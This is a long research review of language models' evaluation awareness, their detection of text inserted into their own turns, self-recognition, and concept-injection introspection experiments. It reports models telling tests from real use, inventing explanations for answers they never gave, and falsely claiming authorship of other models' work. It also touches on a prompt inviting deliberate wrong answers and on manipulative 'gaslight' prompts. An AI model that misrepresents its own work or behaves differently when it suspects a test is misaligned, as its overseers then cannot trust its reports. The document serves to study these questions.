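Devbunova interprets the second probe as having learned the context once format stopped being a shortcut. But the probe may have had another shortcut, because each kind of prompt came from a different source and the language model DeepSeek-V3 had written all the benchmark-style versions of real messages. The probe could have learned to recognise DeepSeek's writing and the dialogue benchmark's style without representing anything about purpose. This is consistent with what Devbunova found when she ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which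 consist of harmful requests written to test models. Neither probe classified any of them as a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters directly whether a transcript came from a test. On 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts, 24 models did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Nayan and colleagues give the human score on that benchmark as 0.819, while Devbunova gives about 0.92, possibly because the figures cover different parts of it. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of only about 0.07.

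On Devbunova's four kinds of prompts, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both correctly identified over 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the real messages in benchmark format. Across models, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so doing well on ordinary transcripts did not predict how well a model did when format no longer helped.

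The results show that the models rely heavily on format when it is the most obvious cue available. The low scores don't show that they lack any grasp of purpose, because the prompts contain little evidence of it. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains no sign that it comes from a benchmark. A user's question rewritten with options A to D looks like an exam question, and a person would probably call it one. Even a reader who understood testing perfectly could fail here.

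Nayan and colleagues also paraphrased SAD's prompts neutrally, which significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. A probe trained on the original wording could still separate the paraphrased tests from the paraphrased real messages, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the models still represent the distinction internally, but their answers don't reflect it. The models may instead be representing topic. If SAD's tests and real messages tend to be about different things, a careful paraphrase would preserve that difference, and the activations would still reflect it.

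### Matching tests to real use

The best control so far uses real and simulated transcripts of the same kinds of work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A model summarised the task in each session, and other models then carried out the same tasks in a simulator, where one more model played the user and made up the tools' output.

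Three Claude models then read pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and tried to identify the test. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The same simulator was much less convincing when the task involved a situation where the model could sabotage AI safety research. All three models tended to identify those simulated transcripts, often citing the sensitive situation and high stakes.

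This separates two causes that most studies mix together. A model may suspect a test because the environment looks fake, or because it would rarely get the task in real use. Souly and colleagues largely removed the first cause, at least for these models, but the second remained. *EvalDetectBench* makes one weakness of the comparison easy to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, while each judge's own model produced the simulated ones, so differences in style between the Claude models may have helped or hindered the judges.

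A model that suspects a test because the stakes are high is using some knowledge of what people normally ask AI systems to do, so it is responding to more than layout. But it is not quite recognising a test, because it would presumably be just as suspicious, and wrong, if a laboratory really did give it such a task. Souly and colleagues point out that an evaluation can still be informative in that case, because the model's suspicion would be the same in the test and in real use. To find out whether the model can do more than spot unusual tasks, an experimenter would need real high-stakes work for comparison, and little of it is on record.

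Making a test word for word the same as a real request cannot settle the question either, because no reader could tell them apart, and a model's failure to do so shows nothing about what it understands. The two versions have to differ in something that reveals the situation without changing the format. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) comes close by keeping each prompt the same and changing only a short note in front of it. On harmful prompts, a note announcing a scored safety evaluation shifted four models' behaviour more than five times as much as a note saying that responses were logged to improve the service. So the models distinguished a test from monitoring, but each note stated which it was.

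A harder version would leave the model to work out its situation for itself. Two transcripts of a coding task might have the same layout, the same length and almost all the same words, but in one the timestamps in the server's log advance normally, while in the other the server answers a request a minute before receiving it. A model that relies on surface features should do no better than chance at telling the two apart, while one that reasons about its situation should realise that the second log is made up.

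In the opposite case, a real request naturally takes the format of a test. For example, a teacher who has drafted a multiple-choice quiz might ask a model to check that each question has only one correct option. The ordinary probe in Devbunova's experiment would very likely have classified that message as a test. A model that understands who wants what from whom should say that the quiz is meant to test the students.

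## Can models tell inserted text from their own words?

The pizza sentence was in documents that someone else had supplied, so Opus could tell that it was out of place only by comparing it with other text. A prefill is in the model's own turn. If someone writes "I'd choose coffee" there when the model was about to answer "tea", the model can also compare those words with whatever it had computed about its reply before they appeared. It could therefore use a record of what it meant to say to notice the prefill.

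A language model keeps a limited record of its own predictions. As it processes a conversation, it predicts the next token at every position, even where someone else has already supplied that token. It stores information from each position and can use it when processing later tokens. If the stored activations favour "tea" and the next word is "coffee", the model could in principle still detect the mismatch when a user asks about it later.

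But the record doesn't identify the writer. If a user pastes in exactly the reply that the model would have given, the identical text produces identical activations, so no model could distinguish the two. A model also occasionally produces unlikely words, so one that relied only on this record would sometimes misclassify its own words as inserted.

Inserted text may also differ from the model's usual replies in style or layout, which any reader could notice. Researchers testing prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own earlier output, therefore have to work out which kind of evidence the model is using.

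### Harmless questions with inserted answers

If a model stops after finding a plan to seize power inserted in its own turn, it may have noticed the tampering, or it may just be refusing harmful content. To avoid this ambiguity, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for questions on which a model has a stable answer and no reason to refuse. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions like "tea or coffee?", with seven paraphrases of each. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable answers to test.

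Suppose a model prefers indie games to blockbusters. The researchers could insert reasoning that leaned towards blockbusters and broke off mid-sentence. They could write the first 25 or so words of the answer. Or they could add a complete earlier reply choosing blockbusters, after which the user asked for one final answer. In the main version, the tested model had written the inserted text itself in a separate conversation, where the researchers asked it to argue for that option. The correct answer was still "not me", because the model hadn't produced the text in the test conversation.

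After the model had continued from the inserted text, the researchers measured resistance and detection. They counted the model as resisting if its final position differed from the inserted one. To test detection, they told the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier content and had it answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted earlier replies when they opposed its preference. It never answered "not me" about untouched text. For the inserted openings,

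balanced accuracy = ½ × (35% + 100%) = 67.5%, or about 68%

The same calculation gives about 55% for the earlier replies. The model that scored 68% was right whenever it answered "not me" but missed about two insertions in three, which is different from guessing slightly better than chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, detecting 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the openings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models detected almost nothing. Each model had its own set of questions, so small differences between models mean little, but these differences are large.

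The wording of the question also mattered. When tested on inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question explained prefilling and listed signs to look for, and 96% when Opus could reason before answering. In that last condition, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Accuracy fell in every condition when the question left out tampering and asked only whether the model had written every word. The conversation therefore contained enough evidence to detect most of the insertions, but a model that reasons first can search the transcript for clues as an outside reader would. Its immediate answers are better evidence of whether it consults an internal record.

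### Returning to a preference without noticing

Balanced detection accuracy and resistance were barely correlated across models, types of insertion and directions (r = 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). This compares averages, so it doesn't show whether detection and resistance occur together within one model's replies. The table gives the combinations for Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues report the two middle columns, and the outer ones are approximate values calculated from the detection rates by subtraction.

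| Inserted text | Detected and resisted | Detected only | Resisted only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Start of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier reply | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

With inserted reasoning, Opus resisted in about 68% of the cases where it detected the insertion (23 of 34) and 38% of the cases where it didn't (25 of 66). This may be because resisting made the insertion easier to detect. Opus was asked about tampering after it had replied, and if it had resisted, the transcript by then contained an argument for one option and an answer choosing the other. In one explanation, Opus pointed out that the reasoning leaned towards saltwater but the answer was freshwater, which anyone reading the transcript could have noticed.

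Resistance alone is poor evidence of self-monitoring, because a model can return to its usual answer without registering that someone else wrote the opening. Resistance also depends heavily on how firmly the model holds the preference. When Wang and colleagues added questions on which Opus had been less consistent, it resisted less on those, but its detection rate hardly changed. On further questions about ethics and motives such as seeking power, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while balanced accuracy in detecting it fell from 67% to 53%.

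Opus also explained the change of mind as its own. After an inserted reply had favoured open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and added, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." Opus hadn't given that first answer, so its explanation was invented, like the shopper's account of why she chose the scarf.

### Style, success and hidden tags

Wang and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 explanations where it concluded that someone had tampered with its text. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that opens a block of reasoning. For inserted openings, 77% mentioned a style unlike Opus's own, and 57% mentioned claims to tastes or experiences that Opus doesn't have. For earlier replies, the most common reasons were again style (69%), then contradictions with the later answer (50%).

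However, the paper's examples of untampered replies in the reasoning condition also open with the visible tag. If most of the untampered replies did, the tag can't have distinguished them from the tampered ones, no matter how often Opus mentioned it.

Changing the text directly is a better test of a cue. The researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 54%. Gemini 3 Flash's odds didn't change, and the rephrasing had no consistent effect on resistance in any model.

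Some of the weaker detectors also disown inserted text when its style is odd enough. Gemma 3 27B disowned 96% of insertions rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect full of "uwu", but only 1% of those in capitals with rows of exclamation marks. Wang and colleagues warn that such text may also lead a model to play a role.

They then made the insertions harder to spot by showing the writer five of the target model's real replies to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% on inserted reasoning. The imitations still argued for the option that the model didn't prefer, so they should still have conflicted with any record of its intended answer. This suggests that both models relied mainly on style when they answered immediately. However, a good imitation also makes most of the individual words more probable, which would weaken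 a signal based on the model's predictions too.

In longer transcripts, other cues interfere, such as whether the work succeeded. The researchers took transcripts of coding tasks, office-type tasks and chats from six models, and asked each model whether it had written the assistant's part. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied writing most of its own successful work.

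The evaluation software accidentally supplied another cue. When it reloaded saved messages by GPT-5.2, it sometimes attached a tag of scrambled characters that the tested model received but people reading the transcripts in the viewer couldn't see. Opus 4.5 cited the tag in one correct "not me" verdict, reasoning that it would not insert hidden tracking data into its replies. With the tags removed, Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts changed by 24 percentage points.

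Opus 4.5 also classified as not its own 88% of 500 transcripts in which an AI agent had already taken seriously harmful actions. The researchers couldn't readily obtain genuine examples of Opus behaving that badly, so they had no measure of how often it would misclassify its own transcripts of this kind.

### Flagging inserted text unasked

Opus remarked on the pizza sentence without being asked, but models almost never do this with a prefill. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on 198 conversations from public collections, replacing single assistant turns with text from other sources. When asked how likely it was that someone had replaced the turn, Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.36, so it tended to find the replacements less suspicious than the originals. When the researchers only asked for help continuing, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its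 replies.

In one of these conversations, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers swapped in a paragraph about LangChain, a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 out of 100 when asked. When told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the paragraph.

This part of the study provides little evidence about whether models keep a record of their intentions, because none of the tested models had written the original turns either. They could succeed by noticing that one turn was unlike the rest.

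The researchers also asked which sentences someone had inserted. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 on this task and GPT-4o-mini 0.55, so Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting and locating an insertion are separate abilities. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are foreign) and recall (the share of foreign sentences that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

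In one example, all 13 sentences of a turn were inserted, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged one. Its precision was 1 and its recall 1/13, which gives an F1 of 0.14. A model that always flags every sentence would have scored 1. The low scores may therefore show only that the Claude models flag few sentences, not that they can't tell which ones were inserted.

### Changes to a model's written reasoning

Researchers have also edited reasoning that a model had written itself. They took solutions to maths problems by two open models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, cut each chain of reasoning in half, altered what remained and let the model finish. They told the models to expect such changes in half of the trials. Even when the researchers deleted or added a large share of the text, the models reported a change less than half the time.

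When the researchers replaced the last sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported tampering in 42% of cases and GPT-OSS in 1.4%. When they only paraphrased that sentence, neither model could identify it better than chance. A paraphrase preserves the model's plan, so it would hardly conflict with a record of the model's intentions. The pirate sentence fits no plan for solving a maths problem, yet the models usually missed it or didn't report it. Written reasoning is often repetitive and disjointed, which may make an interruption look less unusual.

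R1 also reported tampering when nobody had edited its text. This happened in only 0.1% of trials on exam questions about marketing, but the rate rose to 20% when the prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. R1 often got confused about which wrong answer to give and attributed the confusion to interference. It had registered a real conflict in its reasoning but misidentified its source.

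### Recognising one's own writing elsewhere

An older question is whether a model can recognise text that it wrote in another conversation. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews research on this. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had models write summaries and then pick out their own. They reported that several models could do this without special training, that training could make models very good at it, and that models which recognised their own text better tended to prefer it more. The same year, Laine and colleagues found mixed results on a harder task, in which models had to recognise their own continuations of a text.

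Davidson and colleagues, also in 2024, found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested picked the answer they rated best, regardless of who wrote it. That may be the same bias that led Gemini to claim a successful bug fix. It could also explain some earlier successes, since a model that rates its own style highly will often identify its own text correctly by picking the text it rates best.

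*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested the ability again with ten possible writers. When asked to name the writer, models did about as well as chance. When asked whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten was its own. Some models almost never answered "yes", while others answered "yes" for text they hadn't written.

A model's activations may contain more information than its answers suggest. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) had models summarise news articles from a set of 8,192 and found that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish its summaries from human-written ones, even when they were very short. But the classifier could have done this by detecting machine-written text in general, rather than the model's own writing.

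In 2025, Ackerman and colleagues tested whether such a signal affects what a model claims. They found a vector in an open Llama model that controls whether the model claims to have written a text. Strengthening or weakening the vector made the model claim or deny authorship, and the model could be made to falsely claim text it had never written.

None of these experiments can show that a model uses a record of its intentions. In a typical self-recognition test, the text arrives in the user's message, and the model was never about to write it earlier in that conversation. The model has to recognise its own style, as a person might recognise an old essay without remembering writing it.

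### The "bread" experiment

Lindsey looked for the record by changing activations from before the inserted word. The experiment has four steps.

1. The user shows the model a sentence, for example one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asks which word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically disowns the word.
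4. The researcher repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds a vector for "bread" to the activations while the model processes the sentence, before the answer appears. Opus 4.1 then more often accepts "bread" as what it meant to say.

Lindsey ran this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, at five injection strengths and in many layers, and measured how often the model called the word an accident. In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered that rate significantly in a range of layers, with the largest drop slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, Lindsey injected the vector for a random other word, to show that interference alone didn't cause the effect. The timing also mattered, because the rate didn't fall in the same way when Lindsey injected the "bread" vector only during the later question.

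This is better evidence than behaviour alone because the transcript is identical in both conditions. Style may explain much of what Wang and colleagues found, but it can't explain why Opus changed its verdict. The evidence also comes from Opus mistakenly claiming a word it didn't choose. Similarly, if someone added bread to both a shopper's basket and her shopping list, she might accept the bread as hers, and that mistake would show that she had checked the list.

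Among the Claude models Lindsey compared, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest falls in how often they disowned the inserted words, and many others showed smaller falls. The smaller falls are less convincing because each model's score is its largest fall across all layers and injection strengths. If a model disowned 90% of the words whatever the researcher injected, the difference between two rates measured over 50 trials each would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 6 percentage points. The largest of several dozen such differences could easily exceed 10 points by chance.

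Opus also invented reasons for having thought of the word. In the "bread" example, it first said the word was intentional, then called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey didn't count such replies as disowning the word, although someone else might have.

Lindsey suggests that the network has a mechanism that checks whether the Assistant's words agree with its earlier activations. But those activations needn't represent an intention. The injection may have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" later seemed a natural association with a crooked painting. Opus would then still be judging whether the word fits the sentence, as reinterpreted, rather than whether it had planned to say "bread". Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence, so the wording survived the injection, but its meaning to the model may have changed. He accepts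 that the model could be using anything between the raw text and a finished prediction.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) adds some evidence that traces of earlier processing remain readable. It injected a concept into Qwen-32B, an open model, only while the model processed the first turn, so any later effect had to come through stored activations. The model's output probabilities still carried a signal of the injection, and two larger models gave similar results. The experiment didn't involve inserted text, so it doesn't show that models use such traces to decide which words are theirs.

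### Testing for a record of intentions

A more precise version of the "bread" experiment would inject the concept only at the last position before the reply, where the network predicts the first word. If the model still accepted "bread", a change in how it read the sentence would be a very unlikely explanation.

The preference questions could show whether a model is better than outsiders at spotting text inserted into its own turns. An experimenter could take two equally able models, one that prefers tea and one that prefers coffee, and insert a reply choosing coffee into the tea model's turn, closely imitating that model's style. Both models would then judge whether the reply was genuine. If the tea model detected more of these insertions than the coffee model, and the coffee model did better when the roles were reversed, style would not explain the difference. Each model's knowledge of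 its own preferences still might, because a model that has learned that it likes tea can find a reply choosing coffee suspicious without any record of the conversation.

Developers could distinguish between those two explanations by altering the stored activations during the same task. Even a positive result would not show whether the model represents something about its own earlier state or only reacts to an irregularity, a question Singh and colleagues raise about detection in general.

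It would help to ask the model what it had meant to say. Suppose a researcher injects a vector for "ocean" before inserting "bread", the model disowns "bread", and the researcher asks what word it had been about to say. "Ocean" would be a promising answer, but the injected vector also makes that word more likely in general, so the researcher would need to rerun the same conversation and ask for any word at all. If "ocean" comes up much more often in answer to the first question than the second, the model is retrieving something specific from the earlier turn. If it comes up equally often in both cases, or not at all, the model may have registered only that "bread" was wrong.

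## Is detecting an altered internal state self-monitoring?

When a model reports that it did not write an inserted word, it can read that word in the text. Concept injection removes this clue because it changes the model's activations but not the text. Several groups have now obtained accurate reports of these changes, but they disagree about whether the reports come from self-monitoring or from anomaly detection, which registers that something is unusual without representing where the anomaly is.

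### Adding a concept to a running model

Lindsey made most of his concept vectors from one kind of prompt. He asked a model to "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations h just before the reply, and did the same for many other words. He then subtracted the average for the other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average h for other words

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information, and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. To inject the concept, he multiplied the vector by a strength α and added it to the activations at one layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt:

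h′ = h + αv

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h(bread) is (5, 1) and the average is (2, 1), then v is (3, 0). Adding v at a strength of 2 changes an activation of (1, 4) to (7, 4). Every later layer then computes with (7, 4) as if the network had produced it.

A vector made this way may carry meanings besides the intended one. A weak injection may have no visible effect, while a very strong one makes the reply about the injected concept or turns it into nonsense. For example, a strong "vegetables" vector made a model write that "fruits and vegetables are good for me" when the question was about something else.

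### The injected-thought test

In the main experiment, Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. When he injected the vector for "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. With no injection, it said it detected nothing.

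A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. By this measure, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released Claude models made no false claims of an injected thought in 100 control trials. A 20% hit rate with no false positives gives a balanced accuracy of 60%, with all the errors on trials where a concept had been injected.

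The order of words in the reply matters because Lindsey's internality criterion excludes anything a model infers from its own earlier output. A model made such an inference in one trial with a vector for "amphitheaters". It first denied detecting anything, then used the word for no apparent reason, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey did not count such replies. When a model says yes before using the word, it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

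In other failures, the injected concept influenced the model's reply, but that wasn't enough to make the model report it. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

A model might also say yes because that lets it talk about the concept the vector is pushing it towards. To test this, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could now talk about the injected concept whichever answer it gave, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Leaving out the explanation of the experiment had a larger effect. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

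When a model says it detects an injected thought, much of the other detail it gives may be invented. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and the experiment cannot confirm that. Lindsey regards only the detection and the name of the concept as grounded in the internal state. Even naming the concept correctly is less impressive than it looks, because once a model has said yes, the injected vector pushes it towards the right word anyway.

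### Separating an injected thought from the text

An injection might work like a hallucination and make the model process the prompt as if it contained the word "bread". Lindsey checked this by injecting an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence. In one version he asked what word the model was thinking about, and in another he asked it to copy out the sentence. He counted a trial as successful if the model's word was closer to the injected concept than to nine random alternatives and it copied the sentence exactly. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and every model did well above chance.

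So the vector did not simply overwrite the text. However, the model can retrieve different information for each question without comparing what it retrieves. It may draw on early layers, where the activations stay close to the words, when told to copy the text, and on later layers when asked about its thoughts. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising for this reason. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, and the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

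*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a stricter test for models that process images. In a single reply, the model must name the main object in a picture, say whether anyone injected a thought, and name the thought. If the injection makes the model hallucinate, the model should report that the injected object is in the picture.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude, so Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts, including the 50 from the original study, and counted detection and correct naming separately.

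| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False positives without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates exclude garbled and irrelevant replies, which were common at some layers and strengths. There were few control trials. A model that falsely reported an injection 9% of the time would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of making no errors in 30 control trials.

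The wrong guesses are the most informative part of the results. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, Qwen answered "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses. Its other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The wrong guesses look like the words a model produces when it has to name something. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, although the injection prompt by itself didn't make "apple" particularly likely.

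Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change naming without changing detection. In the standard prompt, the model acknowledges the explanation with "Ok." They replaced this with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming rate from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Naming improved more than detection at every layer of both models. Correct names also took more tokens to appear than wrong ones, and became much rarer if the injection stopped before the reply began. Both results suggest that the models often detect a change first, and that continuing to inject the vector supplies the name later.

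On this evidence, detection is content-agnostic: the model can report that something happened without having access to what it was. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this still counts as introspection, and they compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people confabulate. Such detection also fits Lindsey's definition, under which it is enough to recognise that a thought is unusual.

This defence works if the model registers that the disturbance is in its own processing. A person may feel uneasy because she is ill or because the room is strange, and if she sensed only that something was unusual, she wouldn't know whether to examine the room or herself. The models' failure to name concepts doesn't show whether they register a disturbance in their own processing or only that something is unusual.

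Detection also varies by concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The content therefore affects whether the model reports anything, and "content-agnostic" describes only what it can report.

### Whether injection only makes a model say yes

An injected vector could make the model answer yes more often without the model detecting it, by making the model more agreeable or less sure of its usual no. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it would normally answer no to. It did not answer yes more often.

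That control is useful but can miss a bias. Considering only the answers yes and no,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the scores that the network gives the two words. Suppose an injection always raises the difference between the scores by 2 (the numbers are invented). If the question about thoughts starts at −3, P(yes) goes from 5% to 27%. If a question about whether people can breathe underwater starts at −12, P(yes) stays below 0.01%. The same bias looks like detection on one question and leaves no visible trace on the other.

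Comparing the scores themselves avoids this problem. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) did this for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, across eight layers and five injection strengths. An equal shift towards yes on factual questions, such as the one about breathing underwater, entirely explained the shift on the question about injected thoughts, so the standard test measures that model's general tendency to say yes. The researchers point out that much larger models may not have this tendency.

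The two models in Lederman and Mahowald's study apparently don't have a general bias toward yes, since injection made yes less likely relative to no on plain factual questions. But a bias can also be specific to talk of injected thoughts, so they added questions that kept the experimental setting but whose correct answer was still no. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper, but now consider that analysis incomplete and think the answers at those layers reflect a bias created by the prompt.

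At other layers, Qwen claimed injections more often for itself than for another model, but it still agreed with some strange claims. At layer 30 with a strength of 6, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injected thoughts of its own. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the 53.9% in the table suggests, because some of those answers must come from the same readiness to agree.

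### Prompts that imitate an injection

In the standard test, "someone injected a vector" and "my current state is unusual" are always true together, so a model could answer correctly by tracking either. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They inject nothing, but precede the question with a long series of sentences telling the model, for example, that it is obsessed with sushi, that sushi is the key to happiness, and that it must mention sushi in every reply. The model's state may then be unusual, but only because of the unusual text.

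At first, the model could answer only that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each of three models reported an injected thought.

| Model | No intervention | Injected vector | Prompt pushes the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

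Gemma is the clearest case because it reported an injection over four times as often after a manipulative prompt as after a real injection. It would still have looked like a cautious but reliable detector in the original experiment, since it had no false positives on ordinary controls. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern found in Claude, but they also reported injections after many manipulative prompts. Qwen2.5-72B never detected anything, so its results don't support either side.

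With only two answers available, a yes after a manipulative prompt is partly excusable. The prompt really did put a concept into the model's processing, and the model had no way of saying how. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with a conversational prompt:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
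|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported some kind of intervention in 78% of trials with an injection. When it reported an intervention, it called it an injection 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. This suggests at most a slight ability to tell the two apart, and the results varied widely between concepts. With a differently worded prompt, Llama was near chance and leaned towards answering "injected thought". Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing" and didn't distinguish the interventions either.

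Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity. That is fair for these models, but three details limit how far the conclusion extends.

They tried injecting at many layers and kept the setting that gave each model its best detection, which in every model was at layer 8 or earlier. For Llama-3.1-70B it was layer 2 of 80. That early in the network, activations still mostly reflect individual words, so adding a vector is close to changing the input text. A model might confuse an injection there with a manipulated prompt and still distinguish text from an injection two-thirds of the way through the network, where Lindsey made his.

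The conversational results also don't look like pure anomaly detection. Llama answered "nothing" to more than half of the prompts that told it to be obsessed with a word, though those prompts are highly irregular. And when Lederman and Mahowald made their models appear to say "Bread." for no reason, neither model claimed an injected thought unless there was one. Strange-looking text is evidently not always enough to make a model report an altered state, although these were different models and one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than a page of commands.

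Finally, a system can monitor itself and still fail to identify the source of a disturbance. A person may know that she can't concentrate but not know whether coffee or noise is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also accept that a mechanism like their threshold rule could identify injections without any self-monitoring. Their test is therefore good evidence against the claim that these models detect interventions as such, but much weaker evidence about whether they monitor their own processing.

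### The circuit behind the reports

Researchers can narrow down what the models detect by looking inside the network. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly with Gemma-3-27B and 500 concepts. They describe the mechanism using features, recurring patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and switch on or off.

1. By default, a set of "gate" features in later layers promotes the answer no.
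2. An injected vector activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers soon after the injection. Different concepts activate different carriers, and a stronger injection activates them more.
3. The carriers suppress the gates.
4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer yes.

Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the finding that models detect injections they can't name. Similarly, if a house alarm has a sensor in every room but only one bell, someone who hears the bell doesn't know which room set it off.

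The group also tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards yes. They took the average vector of the concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted the average of those it usually missed, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction d, they split every concept vector into a part along d and a remainder r:

v = (v·d)d + r

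Both the part along d and the remainder affect whether Gemma detects a concept. If only the part along d mattered, swapping it between detected and missed concepts should swap their detection rates. For concepts that Gemma usually detected, replacing this part with one from a missed concept reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the remainder instead reduced it to 44.4%.

They also injected the difference between the vectors for two concepts, and then the same difference with its sign reversed. A single direction that makes the model more likely to answer yes could make it report at most one of these two injections. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, it reported both injections in 23.3% of cases.

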